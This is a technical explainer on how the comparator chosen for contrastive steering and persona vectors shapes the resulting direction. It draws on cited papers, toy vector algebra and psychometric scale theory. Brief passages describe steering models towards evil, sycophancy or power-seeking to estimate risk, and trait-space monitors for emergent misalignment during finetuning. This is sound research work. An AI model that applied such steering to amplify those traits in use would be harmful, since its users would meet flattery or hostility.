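# Choosing the two ends of a trait axis for contrastive steering vectors

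## How a steering vector is made from two sets of text

A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a language model's internal activity as it writes, to strengthen or weaken a trait in its output. To find one, researchers usually run the model on one set of text that shows the trait and another that does not, average the internal activity over each set, and subtract the second average from the first. The method needs no retraining, and researchers have applied it to flattery, hostility, humour, risk-taking and a couple of hundred other traits.

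### Activations and directions

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a result from the tokens so far and adds it to the layer's input. The running total for each token is the residual stream, and its value at a given layer and token is an activation. An activation is a vector of 1,600 numbers in GPT-2-XL, a small model from 2019, and of 4,096 numbers at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B.

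A list of 4,096 numbers is also a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. The working hypothesis behind steering is that a trait corresponds to a direction in this space, and that moving the point in that direction changes the text in a regular way. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) provide some of the better evidence in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*. They looked for directions for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour in saved snapshots of OLMo-3-7B, and found usable ones within the first 0.22% of pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. Vectors from early snapshots still steered the finished chat model, so later training seems to inherit these directions rather than build them from scratch.

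### From one pair of prompts to hundreds

The simplest version of the method uses two prompts. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues named it activation addition in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023). They ran a model on the word "Love" and on the word "Hate", recorded the activations at one layer, and subtracted the second from the first. They multiplied the difference by a coefficient to set its strength and added the result at the same layer while the model continued other text. Given the opening "I hate you because", the unmodified model insulted the reader, while the model with the vector added continued "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". At the best layer, a vector for weddings raised the share of GPT-2-XL's completions containing wedding-related words from about 2% to more than 90%.

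The subtraction cancels the activity that the two prompts share. "Love" produces some activity unrelated to affection, because it is also a short, capitalised English word at the start of a text, and "Hate" produces much of the same activity.

One pair is a thin basis, though. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, objected that the two-prompt method did not work consistently across behaviours and broke when the prompts changed. Their replacement averages over hundreds of pairs. Each pair consists of one multiple-choice question written out twice, once ending in the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and once in the letter of the answer that shows its opposite. One question, for example, asks the model whether it consents to a change that would make it use more slang. Agreement counts as corrigibility, the willingness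 to accept correction. Writing $a_i^+$ and $a_i^-$ for the activations at the two answer letters of pair $i$, the vector is

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(a_i^{+}-a_i^{-}\right).$$

In Llama 2 13B Chat, adding this vector raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. The sycophancy vector had a much smaller effect on the same kind of test. Adding it slightly lowered the average probability of the sycophantic answer, from 0.63 to 0.60, when it should have raised it. The vector could still visibly change free text. The smaller 7B model's response to a question about eating only dessert at every meal described this as a great idea with the vector added, but did not recommend it with the vector subtracted.

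Why take a plain average, when there are cleverer ways to find a direction that separates two groups of points? Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, supplied a justification. Suppose we want a single vector $v$ that carries each activation in the second set as close as possible to its partner in the first. Let $d$ be the difference within a pair and $\bar d$ its average. The expected squared miss splits into two parts:

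$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert d-v\rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert d-\bar d\rVert^2 + \lVert \bar d-v\rVert^2.$$

The first part does not depend on $v$, and the second is zero when $v=\bar d$, so the average is the best choice by this measure for any data. In a 7B Llama chat model, the average also outperformed the other methods on all seven behaviours that Im and Li tested. On corrigibility it reached 90% accuracy, compared with 82% for a vector taken from a trained classifier and 68% for the direction along which the differences vary most.

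The proof only identifies the best vector for getting from this particular second set to this particular first set. It doesn't show which second set to use.

### The persona-vector pipeline

Answer letters suit behaviours that a single choice can reveal, but character shows more in how a model writes. In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which come from the model's own free responses under contrasting instructions. Many later papers reuse their method. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes the original method and gives the full materials for its own simplified version, which is a convenient running example.

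A strong language model takes a trait's name and a short description and writes five pairs of system prompts (instructions that come before the conversation), forty questions, and a rubric for scoring responses. One prompt in each pair asks for the trait, which is the target pole, and the other asks for something that contrasts with it, which is the opposite pole. For risk-taking, Kocielnik and colleagues wrote the poles themselves. Their target pole describes someone "risk-seeking and bold" who decides quickly and accepts possible losses. The opposite pole describes someone "cautious and risk-averse" who prefers guaranteed outcomes and settles for smaller gains.

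The questions should allow the trait to show without requiring it. A common question for evil asks what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash. One question in the risk study asks how the model likes to spend a free afternoon. Qwen2.5-7B described skateboard tricks and a rush of adrenaline under the bold prompt, and proposed reading something from a reputable source under the cautious one. The original pipeline samples ten responses for every combination of prompt and question and holds back half the questions for testing, which leaves a thousand responses at each pole.

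The next step is to filter the responses, because models do not always follow their instructions. A second language model, the judge, scores each response from 0 to 100 for how strongly it shows the trait. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) gives the full rule, which is to keep responses to the target prompts that score 50 or more and responses to the contrasting prompts that score 50 or less, and to discard refusals. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also require a minimum coherence score, as do Wu and Henriksson in *Persona Matters* (2026). If a model will not act out one of the poles, the filter may leave almost no responses to average for that pole.

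Kocielnik and colleagues did not use the filter, and their printed samples include disclaimers it would have caught. OLMo-3-7B began its answers about the free afternoon, under both prompts, by saying that an AI has no such experiences. Ministral-3-8B made a similar disclaimer only under the cautious prompt. Subtraction mostly cancels a disclaimer that appears under both prompts, but one that appears under only one becomes part of the vector, along with the caution.

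The filter checks the second side only loosely. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), which made vectors for 240 traits, the judge's scale runs from "not expressed" to "strongly expressed". A response that shows the opposite of the trait and one that merely lacks it can both score close to zero and pass.

The surviving responses then go back through the model, each with its system prompt and question still in front of it. The researchers record the activations at every layer and average them over the tokens of the response, leaving out those of the prompt and the question. Each response, long or short, thus contributes one vector per layer. The last step is the difference of means, which Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, applied to an inventory of 53 traits. Suppose that $m$ responses survive at the target pole and $n$ at the other, and write $r_i^{+}$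 and $r_j^{-}$ for their average activations at layer $\ell$. The persona vector for trait $t$ at that layer is then

$$v_{t,\ell} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} r_i^{+} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} r_j^{-}.$$

The filter usually removes more responses from one side than the other, so the two means come from sets of different sizes. If every response still had its partner, the difference between the means would equal the average of paired differences in the earlier formula.

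The amount of text used to make a steering vector varies a good deal. *Neural Transparency* (2025), which describes an interface for previewing how a customised chatbot will behave, uses 400 responses in total.

| Version | Prompt pairs | Questions for extraction | Responses per pole | Filter on the trait score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues (original) | 5 | 20 | 1,000 | score must match the pole |
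| *Neural Transparency* | 5 | 40 | 200 | above 50 / below 50 |
| Moskvoretskii and colleagues | 5 | 20 | 100 | threshold of 50, plus coherence |
| *Anatomy of Post-Training* | 5 | 240 | 1,200 | at least 50 / at most 50, no refusals |
| Kocielnik and colleagues | 5 | 12 | 60 | none |

### Two uses: steering and measuring

To steer, one adds a multiple of the vector to the activations at a chosen layer as the model generates each token:

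$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \alpha\, v_{t,\ell}.$$

A positive $\alpha$ pushes towards the target pole and a negative one pushes away from it. Layers near the middle of the network tend to work best. The right strength is harder to choose in advance because the length of the raw difference of means varies between traits, so the effect of $\alpha=2$ can be much larger for one trait than for another. Moskvoretskii and colleagues therefore scale the vector to length one and multiply it by the typical length of an activation at that layer, which makes $\alpha$ a fraction of that typical length. Too strong a push ruins the text. *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (Chia, Wong and Pan, 2026) reports incoherent responses from single vectors at $\alpha=2$, a setting that other papers treat as moderate.

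Zeng and colleagues used steering vectors to amplify 16 of 19 general traits in Qwen3-8B, each by at least ten points on the judge's scale from a baseline below 70. In gpt-oss-20b, the same procedure amplified 7 of the traits, partly because that model already showed 7 others by default.

These scores measure how a model writes, and they may not carry over to what it does. Kocielnik and colleagues tested vectors built from descriptions of a disposition, including their persona vector, in four models of seven or eight billion parameters. The vectors shifted answers to personality and risk questionnaires clearly more than random directions did in 31 of 40 comparisons. On two gambling tasks, one with cards and one with balloons, they shifted behaviour clearly more than random directions did in none of 40 comparisons. Vectors built from the models' own choices in those tasks changed behaviour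 in all 16 comparisons but barely changed the questionnaire answers.

Successful steering also does not show that a vector is the one true direction for its trait. The earliest vectors that Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted worked for steering, even though their cosine with the final ones was only about 0.3, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

The second use leaves the model's output alone. One takes an activation and asks how far along the vector it lies, which is the projection

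$$s(h) = \frac{h\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert}.$$

A high projection suggests that the trait is present. *Anatomy of Post-Training* measures the trait in a response by the highest projection among its tokens, then uses that measurement to adjust how strongly the model learns from the response. The difference of means is a usable but limited detector. The same paper used it to find individual tokens that show a formatting habit. Its F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was 0.97 for emoji but only 0.41 for em dashes. A classifier trained on labelled tokens scored close to 1 on both.

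A projection also has no natural zero. The construction fixes only the distance between the averages of the two original sets, which lie $\lVert v\rVert$ apart on the scale. A falling score therefore means movement away from the target pole and towards whatever the vector's builder used as the other pole.

Papers use the same formula but differ in what they subtract. Zeng and colleagues describe the subtracted set as responses that do not express the trait. *Anatomy of Post-Training* uses contrasting prompts that command the opposite behaviour. Turner and colleagues subtracted "Hate" from "Love", but for one of their wedding vectors they subtracted a blank. A neutral term for whatever is subtracted is the comparator. Replacing one comparator with another changes the vector by exactly the difference between their averages. If activations had only two numbers, a target average of (5, 2) minus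 a comparator average of (1, 2) would give (4, 0). With a comparator average of (3, 0), the result would be (2, 2), a direction 45 degrees away. Either could be published as the vector for "evil", because that name describes the first set of text and does not specify the comparator.

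## What "opposite" can mean

Building a steering vector for evil requires text to contrast with the evil text. "The opposite of evil" could mean kind text or morally neutral text, such as a bread recipe. Logicians have separate names for these two kinds of opposite.

### Contradictories and contraries

Two descriptions are contradictories if exactly one of them must be true, as with "kind" and "not kind". They are contraries if they cannot both be true but can both be false. A remark cannot be kind and cruel in the same respect, but a remark about a train timetable is usually neither. "Not kind" therefore covers cruel remarks and everything in the middle ground between kind and cruel.

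There is also more than one kind of middle ground. *The Geometry Of Conceptors In Neural-Activation Spaces* (Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses several versions of the same sentence to test how the comparator affects a model's representation of a concept. For one symptom of depression, the target sentence reports that the speaker's hobbies "have lost all their appeal". In one comparator, the contrary, the hobbies fill the speaker with delight. In another, which describes an ordinary state, they interest the speaker about as much as before. Another version denies the symptom outright and reports that the hobbies "have not lost their ordinary appeal". For opinions about a film, there are two neutral versions. One reports only watching the film in the evening, while the other addresses sentiment directly by reporting no strong feelings about the film.

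In Llama-3.1-8B, the choice of opposite affected how well a direction generalized to unseen symptoms. A difference of means computed from some symptoms captured 80% of the squared length of the difference for unseen symptoms when the comparator was the denial, 35% when it was the ordinary state, and 23% when it was delight. This doesn't show that denial is the best comparator, because the denials probably resemble one another in grammar, so part of the direction may represent negation rather than mood.

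"Not kind" also has no average activation until somebody decides which texts to put in it. Write $\mu_+$ for the average activation over kind text, $\mu_-$ for cruel text and $\mu_0$ for neutral text. If a share $q$ of the "not kind" texts is cruel and the rest are neutral, the vector is

$$\mu_+ - \bigl[q\,\mu_- + (1-q)\,\mu_0\bigr] = q\,(\mu_+-\mu_-) + (1-q)\,(\mu_+-\mu_0).$$

This is a blend of two different vectors, and $q$ sets the proportions. The usual filter does not control $q$, so $q$ can vary between traits or models without anyone having chosen its value.

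### Five comparators

Published methods use five main comparators. In the formulas below, $\mu_d$ is the average activation for the model's default manner, and $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_K$ are the averages for each of $K$ traits.

| Contrast | Comparator | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite contrast | text showing the opposing trait | $\mu_+-\mu_-$ |
| Absence contrast | trait-free text on the same topic | $\mu_+-\mu_0$ |
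| Default contrast | the default assistant | $\mu_+-\mu_d$ |
| Average contrast | the average over many traits | $\mu_+-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\mu_k$ |
| Pooled contrast | trait-free text, subtracted from both poles together | $\frac{1}{2}(\mu_++\mu_-)-\mu_0$ |

*Persona Non Grata* (2026) uses a typical opposite contrast, with 200 pairs of sentences for each of the Big Five personality traits. The sentences in each pair match in length, topic and structure, but one shows the high end of the trait and the other shows the low end. To get a persona low in conscientiousness, the paper reverses the sign of the conscientiousness vector. This assumes that the model represents carelessness as the exact reverse of conscientiousness.

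The default assistant is a convenient comparator because the researcher can let the model answer normally instead of writing an opposing pole. *The Assistant Axis* sampled this default by asking the model 240 questions, once with each of four bland system prompts, such as an instruction to respond as itself, and once with no system prompt, for a total of 1,200 responses. The paper then used the default as the target pole and subtracted the average over a large set of characters, such as ghosts, hermits and jesters, so nobody had to decide what the opposite of an assistant would be.

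The default is not a neutral point, though. Along the first of the main directions in which the same paper's characters differ, the default assistant lay only 3% of the way in from one extreme. Along each of the next nine, it lay at least 27% of the way in from either end. The default activation in Llama 3.3 70B was most similar to the vectors for traits such as patient and diplomatic, and least similar to those for sarcastic and flippant. Subtracting the default from a "patient" activation should therefore leave little of the trait, since both activations contain it. For "sarcastic", the default may act almost as an opposite.

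The default can serve as a baseline outside activation space too. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026) works on logits, the scores that a model gives to each possible next token. It runs the model under a custom prompt and under the default prompt, then exaggerates the difference between the two sets of scores:

$$z = z_{\text{custom}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{custom}} - z_{\text{default}}).$$

The method also allows a prompt for an unwanted behaviour, such as being "overly helpful", in place of the default prompt. The formula stays the same, but the resulting vector points away from that behaviour rather than from the model's usual behaviour.

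Subtracting the average over many traits removes the need to find an opposite for each one. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, took this approach when repeating a Claude Sonnet 4.5 study on Gemma 2 27B. Claude wrote 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, all built on the same 100 topics. Hollowell averaged Gemma's activations for each emotion and subtracted the average over all 171. This is useful for an emotion like surprise, which has no obvious opposite. However, each vector depends on which emotions are on the list. The 171 vectors must sum to zero, and adding twenty more words for sadness would push every other vector further away from sadness.

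Hollowell's method uses neutral text differently, to try to remove differences unrelated to emotion from the emotion vectors. Hollowell also ran the model on 500 unemotional dialogues and found the main directions along which its activations varied, enough to cover half the variance. Removing these directions from every emotion vector reduced the vectors' raw variance by 18%. Each emotion is still compared with the average emotion.

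The pooled contrast has a different purpose from the other four. It looks for what love and hate have in common, rather than for either of them. It is also related to the others by a simple identity:

$$\mu_+-\mu_0 \;=\; \Bigl[\tfrac{1}{2}(\mu_++\mu_-)-\mu_0\Bigr] + \tfrac{1}{2}(\mu_+-\mu_-).$$

An absence contrast is thus the pooled contrast plus half the opposite contrast. It contains the difference between the two poles and everything that separates both of them from neutral text.

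### What the subtraction does

Subtraction does more than cancel what two sets of text share. *Understanding Counterbalanced Subtractions for Better Activation Additions* (ojorgensen, 2023) separates three effects.

The first concerns a large component that all activations share. The average activation at a given layer over ordinary text, which ojorgensen calls the centre, is far from zero and can obscure whatever is specific to one kind of text. ojorgensen averaged GPT-2 XL's activations over fantasy, science fiction and sports stories, then looked up the words each average pointed towards most strongly. The three lists were almost identical, starting with "unthinkable", "enormous" and "massive". After ojorgensen subtracted the centre, the fantasy list included "Elven" and "magical", and the science fiction list included "cosmic" and "interstellar".

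The sports list was still vague, with words like "swirling" and "longing". The sports texts were all stories, so their average contained features of stories as well as sport. Subtracting the average over stories of many genres removed both the centre and the storytelling:

$$(\text{sports}+\text{stories}+\text{centre})-(\text{stories}+\text{centre})=\text{sports}.$$

The new list included "scoreboard", "spectators" and "Wembley". This is the second effect, isolating a feature, which works when the comparator differs from the target only in the feature of interest.

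The third effect appears when the comparator has a feature of its own:

$$(\text{love}+\text{centre})-(\text{hate}+\text{centre})=\text{love}-\text{hate}.$$

Adding the love minus hate vector adds love and subtracts hate. These are two separate changes unless the model already represents love and hate as opposite directions along one line. In another of ojorgensen's examples, GPT-2 Small continued a story about a boy kicking a football. In the unmodified model's continuation, the boy went to the gym. With a fantasy minus sports vector added, he went to a lake, where a strange creature woke him. The vector could have caused this change by adding magic, removing sport, or both, and we can't tell which from the output.

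ojorgensen presented these as anecdotes and had not run a systematic experiment. The algebra holds regardless, as long as one accepts that an activation is roughly a sum of features and a shared centre. All five comparators remove the centre, because it appears with equal weight on both sides of each formula. They differ in what they isolate and in what they add.

### Love and hate in three coordinates

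Suppose, for example, that an activation has only three coordinates, for love, hate and emotional intensity. Loving text lies at (1, 0, 1) and hateful text at (0, 1, 1), because both are intense. Neutral text lies at (0, 0, 0).

The opposite contrast is (1, 0, 1) − (0, 1, 1) = (1, −1, 0). Intensity has disappeared, because both poles had the same amount. The absence contrast is (1, 0, 1) − (0, 0, 0) = (1, 0, 1), which keeps the intensity and does not involve hate. Both could carry the label "love vector". Their cosine is

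$$\frac{1\cdot 1+(-1)\cdot 0+0\cdot 1}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{2}}=0.5,$$

which corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. The pooled contrast is (0.5, 0.5, 1). Its product with the opposite contrast is 0.5 − 0.5 + 0 = 0, so those two are at right angles and have nothing in common.

The effect of adding each vector depends on the text it acts on:

| Vector added | Starting from neutral text (0, 0, 0) | Starting from hateful text (0, 1, 1) |
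|---|---|---|
| Opposite contrast (1, −1, 0) | (1, −1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) |
| Absence contrast (1, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 1) | (1, 1, 2) |
| Pooled contrast (0.5, 0.5, 1) | (0.5, 0.5, 1) | (0.5, 1.5, 2) |

The opposite contrast turns hateful text exactly into loving text. Adding it to neutral text produces love without intensity and pushes hate below its level in any of the examples. The result might be calm affection, or it might be a state the model never reached in training. The absence contrast turns neutral text exactly into loving text. Adding it to hateful text keeps the hate, adds love and doubles the intensity, which seems closer to jealous love than to kindness. The pooled contrast makes neutral text more emotional without favouring love or hate, and it makes hateful text more hateful.

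Im and Li's proof implies that the choice between the two love vectors depends on what the model would write without steering. The absence contrast fits if that text would be neutral, and the opposite contrast fits if it would be hateful.

The choice matters for measurement too. Projecting the three kinds of text onto each vector gives these scores:

| Vector | Loving text | Neutral text | Hateful text |
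|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite contrast | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 |
| Absence contrast | 1.41 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Pooled contrast | 1.22 | 0 | 1.22 |

On the absence contrast, hateful text scores half as high as loving text, only because it is intense. A monitor for affection built on this contrast would raise false alarms during arguments. The pooled contrast cannot distinguish love from hate and measures only how emotional the text is. Real models behave similarly, at least for sentiment, politics and depression. In 119 of 120 fits on these traits, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues found both poles on the same side of a pooled direction's midpoint.

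The average contrast falls between the two love vectors. If the list of traits contains only these three kinds of text, their average is (1/3, 1/3, 2/3), and subtracting it from loving text gives (2/3, −1/3, 1/3). This vector is 30 degrees from both the opposite contrast and the absence contrast. A longer list would move the vector, depending on how many of the added traits resemble hate.

The example gives love and hate separate coordinates, but a real model may not. Suppose instead that one coordinate runs from hate at −1 to love at 1, and the only other coordinate is intensity. "More love" and "less hate" are now the same change, but the opposite contrast is (2, 0) and the absence contrast is (1, 1), so they are still 45 degrees apart. The two contrasts can therefore give different vectors even when a model represents the traits as perfect opposites, as long as both poles differ from neutral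 text in some shared way.

### How published prompts word the second pole

Wu and Henriksson, who used persona vectors to study how models write and grade school answers, name an opposite for each of their seven traits: evil and good, apathetic and empathetic, hallucinating and factual, humorous and serious, impolite and polite, optimistic and pessimistic, sycophantic and candid. These pairs are of different kinds. Optimistic and pessimistic are clear contraries, with realistic expectations between them. "Serious" could mean solemn or just without jokes. Apathy is a target trait defined by absence, since the prompt specifies emotional detachment and minimal engagement, and the positive quality, empathy, is at the other end.

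Even the names of the opposites can shift. Wu and Henriksson list "good" as the opposite of evil and "empathetic" as the opposite of apathetic, but at one point they describe a grader steered away from evil as "empathetic". The slip is understandable because a vector pointing away from evil has no label of its own, and several words seem to suit it.

The second pole can also be a plain instruction. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues steered models towards bad behaviour to estimate how often it occurs without steering. For sycophancy and hallucination, they used contrasting prompts from Chen and colleagues' persona-vector data. They describe the negative prompt as encouraging the model to be helpful, as a standard system prompt would. The resulting vector is therefore close to a default contrast, even though its prompts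 are labelled positive and negative.

One paper's sycophancy vector thus runs from candid to sycophantic, and the other's from ordinarily helpful to sycophantic. The second suits Angell and colleagues, who only need to make sycophancy more common than it normally is. But an ordinary assistant sometimes flatters users too. Without steering, Llama-3.1-8B sometimes told a user who called nine-to-five schedules outdated that many people shared this opinion, and the judge gave that response the highest score for sycophancy. Filtering can remove such responses from the comparator, but this makes it less flattering than the model's default behaviour.

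Some negative prompts describe a different trait rather than the opposite of the target. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, built seven vectors to detect when further training makes a model dangerous. Their prompt for harmlessness describes a safe assistant that refuses harmful requests, and the contrasting prompt describes one that will help with any request "regardless of potential harm". The second assistant is indifferent to harm and very eager to help, but not malicious. Wu and Henriksson's prompt for evil specifies an intention to make people suffer. A model could move far along one of these axes and hardly at all along the other.

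In Nghiem and colleagues' contrast for power-seeking, the negative pole is a model that is "fully corrigible" and welcomes human correction. Corrigibility is also one of their other six traits, so the two vectors share some content by design. Across their four main models, vectors for desirable traits had cosines between −0.20 and −0.45 with vectors for undesirable ones. For power-seeking and corrigibility, part of any negative cosine could come from the prompts rather than from the model.

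Small changes in wording also matter. When Nghiem and colleagues had GPT-4.1 paraphrase all 70 prompts while keeping their meaning, the new vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.88 with the originals. The lowest was 0.65, for power-seeking in Qwen 2.5 7B, which is a considerable change from paraphrasing alone. Changing the comparator alters the meaning as well as the wording.

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) uses pairs of tasks instead of descriptions of character. For sentiment, one prompt is for an enthusiastic review of a product the writer loved, and the other is for a negative review of a product the writer disliked. "Loved" is stronger than "disliked", so intensity would not cancel as it did between love and hate in the worked example. The formality pair contrasts a professional email about quarterly results with a text message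 to a friend, which changes the recipient and the medium along with the tone. Many published pairs also set a desirable pole against an undesirable one, which adds desirability to the differences in the vector.

### Conflicting uses of "bipolar" and "unipolar"

The terms "bipolar" and "unipolar", two of the most common in these papers, do not identify what a trait is being compared with, and two papers with the same lead author use them with opposite meanings. Both papers are about conceptors, which are filters that keep several directions of activity instead of one.

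*Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues, May 2026) calls the difference between the positive and negative poles unipolar, because adding it pushes the model towards one pole only. It reserves "bipolar" for the pooled contrast, which treats both poles alike. In the November paper, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues name the vectors after the text that goes into them, so the difference between two opposing poles is bipolar and any comparison with neutral text is unipolar, even if it puts both poles together on the same side.

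| Formula | May 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| $\mu_+-\mu_-$ | unipolar | bipolar |
| $\frac{1}{2}(\mu_++\mu_-)-\mu_0$ | bipolar | unipolar |

Each usage makes sense within its own paper. But in the love and hate example, the two papers' "bipolar" vectors are at right angles, so someone who carried a finding from one paper to the other would apply it to the wrong vector. Only the formula, or a description of both sets of text, reliably identifies the contrast.

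Psychologists apply the same two words to traits rather than to vectors. A bipolar construct runs from a quality to its opposite, such as hot to cold, while a unipolar construct runs from a quality to its absence. The May paper gives speaking like a pirate as an example of a unipolar concept and recommends the positive-minus-negative formula for such concepts. But pirate speech has no opposite dialect, so the negative examples can only be text that does not sound like a pirate, and the formula becomes an absence contrast. For a trait like warmth or dominance, a researcher can write a convincing opposite, but whether it belongs at the other end of the same scale is an empirical question.

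## How psychologists build two-ended scales

In the 1950s, Charles Osgood, George Suci and Percy Tannenbaum developed the semantic differential, a questionnaire that measures what a word means to people by having them rate it on scales between opposite adjectives. The respondent sees a word such as "winter" above a list of adjective pairs, like warm and cold or kind and cruel, and marks one of seven positions between the adjectives in each pair.

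### Three factors and an ambiguous midpoint

English has thousands of adjectives, so Osgood's group used Roget's Thesaurus to cut them down to a smaller set of pairs. They then applied factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying scales that account for the correlations among many. The same three factors appeared across dozens of cultures: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive). Evaluation explained most of the variation. People who call something soft, for example, also tend to call it kind, so a kind–cruel scale measures a good deal of general approval along with kindness.

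Language models show a similar pattern. In *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) used a survey by Boutyline and Johnston in which 1,750 Americans rated words on scales like Osgood's. They compared the ratings of 301 words on 28 scales with models' embedding matrices, the tables in which a model looks up a vector for each token before its first layer. They built an axis for each scale from the embeddings of ten pairs of antonyms. In three Gemma 3 models, the correlations between the words' positions on these axes and the human ratings were between 0.3 and 0.7. Three factors captured 40 to 55% of the variation across the 28 axes, whereas three factors would capture about 11% if the axes were unrelated. Evaluation was again the first factor, and activity was recognisable. The other factor was closer to vividness than to potency, and ran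 from "plain" to "spicy".

This overlap between scales causes side effects. When Kozlowski and colleagues moved "winter" towards "beautiful" in the embedding matrix, the model also became more likely to call winter kind. Across all pairs of axes, the side effects grew with the cosine between the axes, and reached about 10 percentage points in the smallest model. Rescaling the space can reduce the overlap, but it also lowered the average correlation with human ratings by about 20%. The overlap seems to be part of what the words mean, so choosing better antonyms probably won't remove it entirely.

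The middle of the line is harder to interpret than either end. On the kind–cruel line, a respondent might give a 4, the midpoint, to a timetable because it is neither kind nor cruel, to a strict but devoted teacher because she is both, and to the number seven because the question makes no sense. Fayn, Willemsen and colleagues (2021), in *Full throttle*, warn that two-ended ratings can make mixed states look neutral. Nostalgia, for instance, combines pleasant and unpleasant feelings.

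The same confusion can spoil a neutral comparator. Suppose a researcher who wants an absence contrast for love has a judge rate texts from hateful to loving, and keeps the ones in the middle. Some of these will be unemotional, but others may be half loving and half hateful. In the earlier example with coordinates for love, hate and intensity, mixed text lies at (0.5, 0.5, 1), and subtracting it from loving text gives

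$$(1,0,1)-(0.5,0.5,1)=(0.5,-0.5,0).$$

This is exactly half the opposite contrast. The researcher would have built the wrong vector while believing that the comparator was neutral.

### Specifying the continuum

Tay and Jebb argue in *Establishing Construct Continua in Construct Validation* that psychologists developing a scale usually neglect the continuum between its two ends. Their remedy, continuum specification, has two stages. Researchers first define the continuum by stating what each end means and what quality separates a high score from a low one. They then write questions that cover the whole continuum, choose response options that suit it, use appropriate methods to check how many dimensions the answers have, and consider how people arrive at their answers.

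The most basic decision is whether the trait is unipolar or bipolar. Jebb, Ng and Tay (2021), in *A Review of Key Likert Scale Development Advances*, note that scale developers often leave this implicit. This omission rarely causes trouble in ability tests, because the low end of an ability such as arithmetic is its absence. *Ideal Point Modeling of Non-cognitive Constructs* points out that attitudes and personality traits can be either. The choice determines which questions belong on the scale. For example, a question about sadness belongs on a happiness scale only if happiness is bipolar.

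The two kinds of low end are easy to mix, as an example from the same review shows. To clarify the idea of spousal support, Jebb and colleagues suggest imagining a lack of it, such as dismissing a partner's feelings or failing to help with tasks. Failing to help is an absence of support, but dismissing someone's feelings is closer to its opposite. A language model asked for "unsupportive" responses would probably produce both, and the researcher would not have chosen the proportions.

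A scale also needs to define the degrees between its ends. A high score for a positive emotion could mean that someone feels it intensely or that they feel it often. A similar ambiguity arises in steering, where a response can be mildly sarcastic throughout or neutral apart from one very sarcastic sentence. The persona-vector pipeline averages activations over all the tokens in a response, which blends intensity with frequency. Measuring a trait by its highest projection on any token, as *Anatomy of Post-Training* does, captures peak intensity but not how long it lasts. The two measures could rank the same pair of responses differently.

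Finally, the questions have to cover the full range of the trait. A risk questionnaire that asked only about skydiving and gambling away one's savings would give nearly everyone the same low score. Persona-vector prompts usually describe only the two ends, so they don't show where a mildly cautious response would fall.

### How the response format changes the answer

The numbers printed on a scale affect how people read it. According to Jebb and colleagues, a scale from 0 to 4 suggests that the low end is the absence of the trait, while a scale from −3 to 3 suggests that it is the trait's opposite. Labels from "not at all" to "extremely" likewise imply a one-ended scale, while labels from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" imply a two-ended one.

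A two-ended scale measures which side someone is on and how strongly, while a one-ended scale measures only how strongly. *A classification of response scale characteristics that affect data quality* reports that some respondents avoid the negative side of two-ended scales and that one-ended scales are somewhat more reliable, but it cites only one study for each claim. *Assessing basic/fundamental psychological need fulfillment* warns that the two formats can produce significantly different distributions of answers. Practice varies even within one small field, the study of emotion in music. Among the studies reviewed in *Emotion felt by the listener and expressed by the music* (Schubert, 2013), at least five had listeners rate happiness and sadness separately, and three placed them at opposite ends of one line.

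The judge in the persona-vector pipeline uses a one-ended scale from 0 to 100. That suits a unipolar construct like speaking like a pirate, but for a bipolar construct it measures only one side. Suppose a judge scores three responses for kindness and, separately, for cruelty:

| Response | Kindness | Cruelty | Kindness minus cruelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A train timetable | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A warm compliment followed by a vicious joke | 70 | 70 | 0 |
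| An insult | 0 | 80 | −80 |

The kindness score alone can't distinguish the timetable from the insult. The difference between the two scores, which is what a two-ended scale would record, can't distinguish the timetable from the mixed response. The pair of scores separates all three. Subtracting one one-ended score from the other always gives a two-ended score, but the difference isn't enough to recover the pair.

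Psychologists use the evaluative space grid, which Fayn and colleagues describe, to have people report positive and negative feelings on separate axes. The neutral point is in the bottom left corner instead of the centre. The second rating may still shift relative to the first, and Schubert discusses this contrast effect in human raters. If judges behave similarly, scoring the two traits in separate requests would be safer.

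### Axes from lists of pole words

The closest precedent for steering vectors comes from word embeddings, which assign each word a vector based on the words that usually appear near it. Researchers build an axis by averaging the vectors for one list of words and subtracting the average for an opposing list. A persona vector is the same difference of means, computed from responses instead of words.

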